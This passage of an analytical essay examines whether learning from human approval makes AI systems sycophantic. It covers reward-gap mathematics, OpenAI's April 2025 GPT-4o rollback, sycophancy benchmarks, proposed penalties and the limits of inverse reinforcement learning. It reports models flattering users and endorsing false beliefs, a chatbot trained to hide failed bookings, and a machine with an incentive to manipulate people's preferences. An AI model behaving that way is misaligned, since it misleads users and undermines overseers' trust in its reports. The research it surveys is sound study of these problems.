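Suppose 30% of the starting answers agree with the false belief, and agreement gets a reward of 1 while correction gets 0. At strength 1, the agreeing answers have a weight of 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and the corrections have a weight of 0.7, so agreement rises to 0.815 / 1.515, or about 54%. At strength 2, the weight of the agreeing answers is 0.3 × 7.389 = 2.217, and agreement rises to 76%.

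Small differences in reward can have large effects if optimisation is strong. A difference of 0.24, the most that any one feature in hh-rlhf could account for, would raise the share of answers that agree with the user from 30% to 83% at strength 10 if nothing offset it. On a question with a false premise, the reward for truthfulness would offset some or all of it. The effect also depends on the starting share. If only 1% of answers agree at the start, a reward of 1 for agreement raises that to about 3% at strength 1 and 7% at strength 2, so optimisation has little agreement to amplify when a model is already confident of the facts.

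When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the best-scoring answers. Suppose corrections all score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the tenth is persuasive enough to score 4. The average agreeing answer then scores −0.5. At strength 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%, but at strength 1 it rises to 71%, because the persuasive answers now get much more weight. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect sycophancy to decline.

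Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, weighting each answer by U^(n − 1), where U is the share of starting answers that score no higher than it does. A larger n therefore also favours whatever is common among the top-scoring answers.

### From raters' bias to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the rate P at which raters choose the agreeing answer into log odds, log(P / (1 − P)). They then average these log odds over all mixed pairs to measure raters' bias. If raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreement and correction.

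The gap can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The log odds are 0.41 in the nine pairs and −4.60 in the other, so the average is −0.09. Raters chose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the mean reward is higher for correction. Shapira and colleagues show that when raters don't follow the formula exactly, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

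They suggest two reasons why raters might be biased. A rater may favour the answer that sounds more supportive of the user, even if she doesn't share the user's belief, or she may share the belief and reward an answer that agrees with her. Because of the second, they conjecture that feedback from the people who wrote the prompts makes systems more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture but doesn't test it.

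To see how often reward gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a different model write n answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher on average and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

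This is good evidence for premise 3, because the optimiser exploited a preference for agreement where one existed. It is less useful for premise 2. No human rater judged these answers, so the experiment can't show whether the reward models had learned a real bias in raters' choices or had mispredicted those choices. On most prompts, the reward was also higher for correcting the user.

The theory also makes sense of some mixed results from 2023. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. This reduced how often the model adopted a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's mistake about a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, biased feedback on users' arguments and repeated mistakes became more common, but the researchers report no such growth in the adoption of wrong answers. With an older model and a different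 reward model, biased feedback and the adoption of wrong answers increased, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. Only biased feedback grew in both training runs. When asking for feedback, the user has said they like the argument and may have stated nothing false, so a truthful answer has less chance of being preferred for its accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

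OpenAI had published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, earlier that week. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

According to the second post, OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with fresher data and changes to how memory was handled. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the votes had probably added to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

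OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same sort of approval. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' verdicts over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

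The OpenAI case is one of the best examples of a rater-directed Goodhart effect in a commercial product. Users rated the answers favourably while the model's behaviour got worse by OpenAI's own standard. Unlike the users who never saw a failed booking, these users had read in full the answers they approved of. But OpenAI gave no figures and had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the votes.

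The episode is also stronger evidence against some kinds of human feedback than others. The votes came from users rating individual replies to their own messages. OpenAI did not describe its primary reward signal, but if that signal relied on comparisons by trained raters, one kind of human feedback had been limiting the effect of another. User feedback was also part of the evidence that led OpenAI to reverse the update within three days. People may have judged the model differently after a weekend of use than when voting on a single reply, which would be a difference between immediate and considered approval.

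### How sycophantic current models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to provoke unwarranted agreement. The messages varied in subject, kind of pressure and how open the user seemed to disagreement. The share of answers with unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, and some of the Claude models were close to zero. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

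The researchers then put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with memory might. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement. These results show that a trained model can adapt its agreement to the person it is talking to, which Williams and colleagues had found in a more extreme form with simulated users who were easily led. The users in this test were invented, so the figures don't show how often real users get sycophantic answers.

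*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a simple statement of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Those tests used different prompts as well as earlier models, so progress can't account for all of the gap between their results and the best 2026 results.

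Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study, published that spring, of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The company found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described the two subjects as exceptions. Raters have little to check an answer against on either subject.

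The range of sycophancy rates among current models is evidence against the strongest version of the critique. Anthropic also trains its models on preferences, so a model trained this way can still have a rate near zero on a test designed to provoke agreement. Comparisons may not have produced those low rates, because the company uses other methods too and may have aimed some of them at sycophancy.

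### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Defenders of RLHF can point out that models can be sycophantic before RLHF begins. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, and inferred that earlier training on ordinary text and example answers probably contributed. People who write online often agree with whoever they are answering, so a model that imitates them will too.

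Language models revise their answers as new information enters a conversation, which is usually what users want. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that a model gives in to a mistaken user when it updates this way but treats a bare assertion as stronger evidence than it is. This explanation does not depend on approval. In the experiments, when an apparently reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, models agreed with the source more often than with the user. A system that had learned only to please would be expected to agree with the user.

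These findings weaken the inference from a sycophantic chatbot to biased raters, but they do less to show that training isn't a cause. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a biased reward can increase agreement only if the starting policy already agrees some of the time, so an existing habit doesn't rule out an effect of training. Sharma and colleagues also observe that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, and this didn't happen.

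### What corrections add to the comparisons

Sharma and colleagues tested a simple correction for sycophancy. Before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised to provide it. With this preface, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish truth from flattery better than its ordinary scores suggested, perhaps because of what it had learned from text before it was trained on any comparisons.

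The reward model still has to distinguish truthful answers from false ones. In a harder test, the researchers told a model to argue for misconceptions and used Claude 2's ordinary reward model to choose among 4,096 of the resulting answers. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With a perfect judge, the figure would have been about 25%, because for some misconceptions the model never produced a truthful answer.

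Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/s) × log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the example where agreement earns 1 extra unit, λ is exactly 1 at any strength, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with the rare persuasive answers, λ is about 1.76 at strength 1, even though the average agreeing answer scores less than a correction. They prove that among all policies that don't agree more than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible, but it does not remove the sycophancy that was there at the start.

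A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs. They tested neither version, but cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

Both versions need a program that detects agreement, but users often only imply their views. Training may also produce answers that endorse the user in ways the program misses. And someone has to know which beliefs are false, since a penalty on all agreement would also penalize the system for agreeing with users who are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that interventions against sycophancy may make models less responsive to anything in the conversation, including good evidence.

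Corrections like these count against the claim that a system trained on human verdicts is bound to flatter. But they also support part of premise 2, because each adds a standard of truth that the raters' choices had not conveyed strongly enough. A developer can apply that standard much more easily to a question about the sun's colour than to one about someone's marriage.

### Whether positive preferences are the fault

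Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that better data cannot cure sycophancy because the fault lies in asking people which answer is better. That depends on accuracy, tone, length, the user's expertise and many other interacting factors. A comparison reduces these to a single choice, which still reflects agreement with the user because agreement is a simple surface feature. Asking what is wrong with an answer gets more definite replies, such as that it contains a false statement or a contradiction. Prohibiting such a fault permanently rules out some answers, so Cheng expects that enough prohibitions will leave mostly acceptable ones. He compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirming cases can prove.

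The paper contains no experiments. Its main evidence comes from methods that learn from bad answers alone, including one that matched standard reinforcement learning on maths problems by penalising wrong solutions without rewarding right ones. But a program can check the answers to maths problems, so that method may have succeeded more because it had a reliable test of correctness than because it used negative feedback.

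People can also misidentify errors. A crowd worker who believes a persuasive falsehood won't report it as an error, and may report the correction instead. Negative feedback from simulated users also taught Williams and colleagues' chatbot to hide failed bookings. The user votes that OpenAI blamed for the GPT-4o update included thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up.

Cheng's strongest claim is that sycophancy is built into positive preferences. If so, a preference for unwarranted agreement should appear wherever people compare answers, but in Community Alignment it was absent or reversed for several kinds of claim. He also cites Sharma and colleagues for the view that Claude's written principles make it less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. Their tests of 2023 models don't support this. GPT-4 was the most resistant to users' wrong suggestions, and Claude 1.3 was the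 most likely to admit mistakes.

Written criteria do not keep agreement out of the reward either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 admirable qualities, chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. The request did not mention agreement, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. For each quality, the researchers trained one small Llama model with an AI judge that applied the rubric, and another with a rubric for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The difference is modest, and for 20 qualities picked at random it went in both directions, but no human rater made any of the choices that produced it.

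Cheng accepts that prohibitions can't do everything. He would use them for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and keep positive preferences for helpfulness, creativity and tone. Raters would then no longer have to judge many plain falsehoods, but they would still decide how supportive an answer should sound, where agreement with the user is hardest to tell from kindness.

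## Whether behaviour reveals values better than judgments do

Premise 4 of the critique is that another way of learning what people want avoids the problem with approval. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an obvious candidate. It learns from what people do, such as how they drive home, rather than from their verdicts on answers, which flattery can sway. But behaviour includes mistakes, and a machine meant to help a person has to tell her mistakes from the rest of what she does.

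### A complete record of behaviour

Christiano, who is listed first on the 2017 paper on comparisons, set out this difficulty in a post that later appeared in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do, including what she would say, after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the practical difficulties of real IRL, but he thinks it is still wide open.

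The table lists her actions without marking the mistakes. If she always misses the turning for the airport, the table predicts that she will, and a machine that copies the table will miss it too. To drive better than she does, the machine needs an error model, which specifies where her actions depart from her goals. Christiano describes the error model as "the main affair", because it determines which parts of her behaviour the machine keeps.

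Machine learning usually improves a model by checking its predictions against data, but this can't always identify the right error model, because two error models can predict exactly the same actions and disagree about which were mistakes. IRL researchers have mostly assumed a simple error model, such as random noise in people's choices. Christiano expects a realistic account of how people depart from their goals to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is built to optimise wouldn't help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

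He accepts that simple error models have been good enough for IRL on narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, and that researchers can already build systems that watch users, ask them questions and help. He has doubts about using IRL for tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where people would want the machine to decide better than the best available experts. A machine can match the experts by imitating them, but to do better it needs a model of their mistakes.

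### The chess player's queen

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned a similar worry into a theorem. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her biases and limitations. Her behaviour π is what the planner produces from the reward:

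p(R) = π.

The machine's only data is the person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

Suppose a chess player moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and loses the game. A machine has watched her for years and knows what she would play in every position. At least four explanations fit everything it knows:

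| What she wants | How she chooses her moves | What losing the queen was |
|---|---|---|
| To win | She looks a few moves ahead and sometimes overlooks a capture | A mistake |
| To lose | She plans in the same flawed way, but for the opposite of what she wants | A rare success |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits | Neither |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She always picks the move she wants most at that moment | What she wanted |

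A helpful machine would warn her about the pawn if the first explanation were right and say nothing if the second were. Watching more games would not show which explanation is right, since all four predict every move she will make. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL. If the machine knew that she always acted optimally, it could narrow down her goals by watching her in other environments.

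The ambiguity can lead to serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible, and by the theorem, that reward function also fits the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the first explanation is the simplest, as most people would say it is. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the player's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The third and fourth explanations are close to this minimum because they add very little to the description. One needs an instruction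 to ignore the goal and follow the table, and the other needs a rule that gives 1 point for the move in the table and 0 for any other. The second explanation differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, so simplicity doesn't show whether the player wants to win or lose.

This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-letter name, and Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude such languages only by calling them unreasonable. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these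 people wanted would have to state how much of each offer was bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds, so any particular account contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation cannot be much shorter than the absurd ones, so simplicity gives little reason to choose it.

Yet people constantly infer one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, which nobody could have learned from observation alone. Anyone watching the chess game would assume that players usually try to win. If she groaned when the pawn took her queen, they would also assume that the groan was sincere. But the groan alone doesn't show that she wanted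 to win, because it is also in the table, and a player who did everything backwards would groan at her successes.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the decision procedure may help. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. If her procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants him to win. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

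### Two choices with different sets of options

The critics and defenders of comparisons often discuss demonstrations and judgments as though they were different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both into one formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and give the chance that she picks option c as

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / sum of e^(β × r(c′)) over every option c′.

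r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for, and β is how reliably she picks options with higher rewards. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as assuming the least about a person who settles for choices that are good enough on average.

For a comparison, the options are the two clips or answers on the screen, and with β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done. The formula also covers other evidence, such as a person switching a robot off, where the other option was to let it keep running. A row of neatly arranged shoes by the door is also evidence that somebody wanted them that way.

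A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it rules out more alternatives. Choosing one of two options conveys at most one bit, while choosing one of 1,024 routes can convey up to ten. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, her choice shows that she doesn't want the robot on the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates a path, she also shows that she wants the robot to reach the goal, because she could have ended the path elsewhere.

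However, the machine's inference depends on an assumption about which options she was choosing between. The commuter, for example, may use the slow road because she has never heard of the motorway. If the machine counts the motorway among her options, it will treat her choice as a rejection of it. By the formula with β at 1, someone who valued the motorway 2 points more than the slow road would take the slow road only 12% of the time, and would take it twenty days in a row less than once in a billion billion. After twenty such days, the machine will assign almost no probability to her valuing the motorway that much, although she would use it tomorrow if someone told her about it.

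Someone who compares two outputs knows that both exist. What she sees may still mislead her, as it misled the raters who watched the robot hand, but the developer knows what she was shown. The developer has to make assumptions about how well she can judge the two outputs, whereas interpreting a demonstration requires assumptions about the person's knowledge, her skill and the options she considered.

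The kind of feedback a person chooses can itself be evidence of what she values. If she switches a robot off when she could have nudged it onto another path, she probably thought all the paths she could have nudged it onto were bad. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in a small world with lava, and a robot that took account of the kind of feedback the person had rejected learned more than one that didn't.

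### Judging what one cannot do, or wishes one did not do

A chess player needs very little skill to recognise her mistake once a pawn has taken her queen. If asked to compare that game with one in which she kept her queen, she would immediately pick the second. A machine given only her moves needs a model of her errors to infer that preference.

The advantage is larger when nobody can demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues trained the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg, which few people could have demonstrated. The training used 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour. IRL can outperform the demonstrator, unlike a system that only copies her, but only if its model of the demonstrator's errors is accurate.

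Judging isn't always easier than doing. A club player who sees a program give up its queen for a winning attack may mark the move as a blunder, especially if the clip ends before the attack succeeds. A machine could learn such sacrifices from a grandmaster's games, but the club player's judgments would train it to avoid them. Behaviour is good evidence when the person acting knows more than the available judges and usually does what she means to do.

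People often don't do what they mean to do. For example, they stay up late watching videos and regret it in the morning. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models users who choose partly on impulse. It argues that a platform that learns only from engagement, such as clicks and time spent, can misread what its users want even if it is trying to serve them.

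Suppose a reader clicks on a gossip story instead of a long report 88% of the time. With β at 1, the formula gives the gossip a value 2 points higher for her. At the end of the week, someone shows her the same pairs and asks which she is glad to have read. She picks the report 73% of the time, so the report now seems to be worth 1 point more. The formula fits both sets of choices, but they can't both be reliable evidence of the same goals, so a developer has to decide which set contains the mistakes.

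Defenders of judgments would trust the second set, because she has read both pieces and is answering a direct question. That is reasonable, but it is also a normative assumption. She may be describing the reader she would like to be, and might cancel her subscription if she got only long reports. People also put more thought into some judgments than others. The thumbs-up votes that OpenAI used for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o were judgments, but users gave them on the spot, so in that respect they were closer to clicks than to an answer at the end of the week.

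### What the experiments of 2017 and 2018 found

The first large experiments with comparisons tested whether people could use them to convey a known goal. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games, which already have a score, and hid the score from the system. After the system had learned from comparisons alone, they used the score to measure its performance.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, the system did slightly better than with the reward itself. The researchers suggest that the fitted reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Such credit caused the system to stall in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, but it seems to have helped here. People's comparisons ranged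 from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. They did better than the program's on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour clips in which it stood upright.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system learned a good deal in most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the system did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. Collecting all the comparisons before training worked badly. In Pong, a system trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

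Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations a year later. They pointed out that a person supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour through comparisons, and that a system exploring at random may never do anything worth comparing. Their system therefore began by imitating an expert's games and then improved through comparisons. It beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and played better than the human expert in two. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the system made no progress from comparisons alone, but a single demonstrated game was often enough for a large improvement. In Enduro, demonstrations worsened performance because the expert had played relatively poorly.

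This fits what Jeon and colleagues later found in their own test environments. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, when the robot had learned little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later, when it still had to learn the details.

When human contractors made the comparisons instead of a program that used the game's score, the results were clearly worse in three games, better in one and similar in most of the rest. The contractors tended to favour clips where the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the system repeated fruitless behaviour.

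In Montezuma's Revenge, part of the problem was that the human rater penalised the player's death, while the game's score doesn't. The researchers treated the score as the truth, so they counted the rater as wrong, but she may have accurately reported what she wanted. An experiment with this design can't show whether a rater judged badly or had different goals.

Neither experiment compared learning from judgments with IRL, since Ibarz and colleagues' baseline was imitation. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites a 2018 study by Tucker and colleagues in which leading IRL methods failed on the same kind of game, Atari, even with near-perfect demonstrations and extensive tuning. That helps to explain why engineers preferred comparisons at the time. But it is weak evidence about values, because the algorithms could have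 failed for technical reasons even if the demonstrations contained everything they needed.

### The same theorem applied to raters

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to comparisons as well as demonstrations, because picking A over B is also behaviour. Suppose a rater picks A 73% of the time. A may be worth 1 point more to her, with β at 1. It may also be worth 1 point less, with β at −1, in which case she tends to pick what she likes less. Or she may want nothing and pick A at that rate out of habit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues' proof that ideal comparisons determine a rater's returns avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes the choice formula.

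Defenders of comparisons therefore can't use the theorem against IRL alone. Christiano's version of the problem covers what people say as well as what they do, so asking them directly doesn't avoid it. Each method needs a normative assumption, and the dispute is about which assumption is closer to the truth. Learning from comparisons assumes that people usually pick the better of two things they have seen. IRL assumes that people's actions roughly serve their goals, given everything they could have done. The first assumption is narrower, but raters also have biases that matter. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims.

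IRL has an advantage on premise 3, which concerns how optimisation exploits errors in the evidence. If people gave their demonstrations before training began, the policy can't have influenced them. In RLHF, raters judge outputs from a policy already trained towards whatever earlier raters approved of. A policy trained on an inferred reward can still exploit mistakes in that reward, so the prediction gap remains.

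Behaviour loses this advantage once the machine acts on people while learning from them. An advertiser's system may show someone a manipulative advertisement, see her buy the product and conclude that she likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine uncertain about a person's goals can have reason to change her behaviour deliberately. Suppose that, left alone, she will get 5 units of what she wants. The machine could instead persuade her to pursue something easy to supply, which would be worth 1,000 units if it were her real goal and nothing otherwise. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to that being her real goal, persuading her has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. That is more than 5, so the machine persuades her, and she then behaves as if she had wanted it all along.

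### Putting people's biases into the model

IRL researchers don't have to assume that people are rational apart from some noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. It describes how researchers can improve these models by adding known biases by hand or by trying to learn the model of behaviour from data.

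Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took the first approach in 2015, inferring a person's biases and preferences together. One bias they considered was hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay reduces a reward's appeal steeply at first and then more gradually. A common formula for the appeal of a reward that is t hours away is reward / (1 + kt), where k measures impatience.

Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. Getting up early is worth 10 to her, but the benefit comes three hours after the alarm. Staying in bed is worth 5 immediately. Hyperbolic discounting divides each value by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in hours and k is set to 1 here. When the alarm rings, staying in bed is worth 5 and getting up is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she stays in bed. Eight hours earlier, staying in bed was worth 5/9 = 0.56 and getting up was worth 10/12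 = 0.83, so she set the alarm. A model with hyperbolic discounting explains both actions with one set of goals, and a machine using it could help her get up. Under a model with only random noise, one of the two habits would have to be a long run of accidents.

This is a good answer to the complaint that IRL takes bad habits at face value. But the modeller, not her behaviour, determined that the 10 and the 5 are what she really values and that the discounting is a bias. Someone else could fit the same behaviour by supposing that she really does care less about her later self and that setting the alarm is the mistake.

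Rohin Shah and colleagues tried the second route in 2019, learning people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. The theorem gives reason to expect this difficulty, since some of the prior knowledge has to come from outside the behaviour.

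Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias in small random environments, and had a machine infer which of 64 reward functions each person had. For seven of the eight, some degree of bias made the person's goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, as long as the machine had the right model and enough data. For example, a far-sighted driver merging into traffic may stay in her lane whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed will reveal it by starting to overtake, even if that gains her nothing in the end. Raters' errors help in a similar way, since they show how much better one option is than another.

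When the machine modelled a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed only noise. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function. If researchers checked the inference by asking people what they wanted, they would be relying on judgments.

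### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goals. Hong and colleagues found one result supporting each answer.

When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can ruin the inference. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues could construct a person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true goals are far from the inferred ones. If the goal is a number between 0 and 1, the inferred number is wrong by more than 0.7. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like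 this.

Their good news needs a condition, which they explain with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts that someone with her goals would act. The constant c is larger when actions depend more sharply on goals. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. A better model that reduces the divergence to 0.005 lowers that limit to 0.1. However, Hong and colleagues also found simple navigation problems in which the condition fails.

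They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers began with a model that assumed near-perfect flying and gradually mixed in the players' real behaviour. The machine's estimate improved steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

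This is encouraging for tasks like the game, where the researchers knew what the players were trying to do and the machine had only one number to infer. The bound is harder to use in ordinary life, because the divergence compares the person with a model of someone who has the same goals, and a developer can't measure it without already knowing those goals. For example, a model in which the backwards chess player wants to lose predicts every move correctly, but it is badly wrong about how a person who wants to win would play. Hong and colleagues warn that developers who rely on the bound when its condition fails could get disastrously wrong results without noticing.

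Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. They consider human behaviour much more complicated than any of the standard models. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' bound, which holds only when its condition is met and assumes that the data would identify a single correct reward if the model were right.

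Learning from comparisons can also go wrong if the developer's model of the raters is wrong, for example if it doesn't allow for raters who sometimes pick at random. But developers can check a model of raters more easily than a model of everything people do. They can include pairs with known right answers among the comparisons and count the raters' errors, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did with their reading questions and programs. Researchers could check a model of behaviour in a similar way in Lunar Lander, because they had set the players' goal. These checks are impossible when nobody knows the right answer or the person's real goal.

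## Whether approval after reflection is a good target

Critics of RLHF use "approval learning" as a complaint, but Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, argued in 2014 that machines should aim at approval, as long as that approval comes after reflection. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

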